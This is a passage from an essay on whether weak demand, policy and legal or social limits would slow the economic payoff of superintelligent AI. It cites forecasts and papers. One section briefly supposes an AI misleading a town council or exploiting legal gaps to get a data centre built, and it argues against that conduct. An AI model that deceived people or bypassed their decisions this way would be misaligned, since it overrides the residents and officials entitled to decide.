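Which of these occurs depends on numbers that nobody knows, including how quickly competition reduces AI companies' profits, how soon their products become obsolete and how much their profits depend on consumers. The dependence on consumers is the most doubtful, because a company that designs a better robot can sell it to other companies. In Binder's fastest path, a hypothetical planner, who needs no customers, raises investment towards 90 per cent of output while people consume no more than they do now. Private investors would invest that much only if they expected someone to buy more in the end, or if they enjoyed accumulating wealth for its own sake, as Patel thinks some of the richest people already do.

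The same shift of income towards owners could help pay for AI. Caballero (2026) argues in *Speculative-Growth and the AI "Bubble"* that because owners save more, investors accept lower returns, which supports a rapid build-up of capital. However, the boom is fragile because it lasts only while investors continue to believe in it.

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas calculates what it would take for output to shrink. In his example, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they earn, owners spend 20, and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 5 per cent. The spending that doesn't depend on income rises only from 38 to 40 units, because people soon have enough of the cheaper goods. Output falls from 100 to about 52. But the example assumes that the money owners save is not invested, and that they find almost nothing new to buy. If the spending that doesn't depend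 on income doubled instead, output would hardly fall. Imas thinks a contraction is unlikely and expects weak demand only to slow growth.

Governments could do a lot to prevent even that. Imas suggests a fund that gives everyone a share of the income from capital, as Alaska's does with its oil money. In the example of the economy that doubles, suppose a government moved 40 of the 140 invested units to households. People would consume 100 units instead of 60, and investment would still be five times as high as before automation. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, find that central banks can turn a slump caused by automation into a boom by keeping interest rates low, though not without difficulties. All of these remedies require political agreement, but none requires more intelligence than a good economist has.

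Weak demand might still delay superintelligence. According to the BIS, the five largest operators of data centres will spend more than a trillion dollars on AI equipment and buildings in 2025 and 2026, faster than their earnings can support. The economist John Quiggin asks in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026) whether demand for computing will grow fast enough as it gets cheaper. If the price halves, use must more than double for the industry's revenue to grow. Quiggin leans slightly towards expecting that AI will transform coding and mathematics but leave many other fields largely unaffected, and that most of the money invested in data centres will be lost. As evidence on the other side, Patel points out that one of Nvidia's older AI chips, the H100, costs more to rent than it did three years ago.

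The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains how disappointing sales could slow progress in AI. Consumers' trust in AI is still low on average, and many companies struggle to use it well. If revenue fell short, AI companies might sharply reduce their investment, and the computing power used for training would grow much more slowly than its recent rate of about fivefold a year. Weak demand for AI at or below the expert level could therefore leave too little money to develop AI beyond that level.

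### Competition, new firms and better products

People who expect these limits to weaken often argue that countries that delay will fall behind their competitors. If one country keeps growing at 2 per cent a year while an equally rich neighbour uses AI to grow at 5 per cent, the neighbour will be almost 80 per cent richer after twenty years. If the neighbour grows at 15 per cent, it will be eleven times as rich. Few governments could ignore a gap that large, especially if the neighbour also gained military power.

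This is a strong argument that countries will eventually adopt expert-level AI, but it doesn't show that they will go further. A country that stopped at the expert level would fall behind only if superintelligence added a lot, which is the point in dispute. If the sceptics are right about diminishing returns, competition would put little pressure on it to adopt superintelligence.

New firms can also bypass old ones, which requires cheap AI more than brilliant AI. A start-up that can rent the work of a hundred competent accountants and programmers needs much less money from investors, which addresses the weakness that *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* finds in young firms. A reader of EIG's essay added that an AI can pass on everything it has learned to another AI in seconds, so knowledge might spread between firms much faster than it does now. Expert-level AI would have this advantage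 too. But new firms need the same licences as old ones, and a town can turn down either kind of firm.

A better product can win approval where a cheaper one cannot, so superhuman ability could matter a great deal. Patients would press much harder for access to a drug that stopped Alzheimer's disease than for one that slowed it slightly. Residents who oppose a data centre that only raises their bills might accept one that helped to cure their parents. But many objections can be met more easily, with money and ordinary engineering. A developer can build its own power supply, use less water and pay for any increase in local bills.

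### Limits that people choose to keep

An AI might also get a data centre built against a town's wishes by misleading the council or finding a gap in the law. The people who opposed it would be right not to count this as a benefit. Amodei argues that an AI with good values would obey the law, and the same argument implies that it would not deceive people. Forecasts that treat every refusal as an obstacle for intelligence to overcome therefore overstate what a well-behaved superintelligence would achieve. They may also understate what a badly behaved one could do.

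A law-abiding AI could still loosen many limits. It could redesign a project so that the neighbours no longer object, find a town that wants it, or explain a rule's drawbacks honestly and leave the decision to voters. It could not legitimately get around a patient's refusal of treatment, or a preference for a human judge that people still hold after fairly considering the alternatives.

Some legal limits deserve less respect than others, because the people who set a limit are often not the ones it harms. A licensing rule may protect lawyers' incomes at the expense of people who cannot afford a lawyer. A town that refuses a data centre avoids the noise, but patients elsewhere may wait longer for a treatment. An AI that respects the law would obey both rules, but its obedience doesn't make them right, and people can still change them.

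The value of extra intelligence depends on whether people delay a project or refuse it. A fixed period of public consultation, like a drug trial, delays results from expert-level AI and superintelligence equally, so superintelligence keeps its lead. A permanent refusal removes the lead, but only for that project.

When people can consider only a few proposals, the quality of ideas can become more important relative to their number. Suppose a city council can examine ten projects a year. Expert-level AI might submit a thousand, of which the best ten are worth $10 million each to residents. A million more copies of the same AI would add little, since the council already has more good proposals than it can study. If superintelligence could find ten projects worth $30 million each, and residents approved them all, they would gain $200 million more a year than from the expert-level AI's best ten,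 without anyone bypassing the council.
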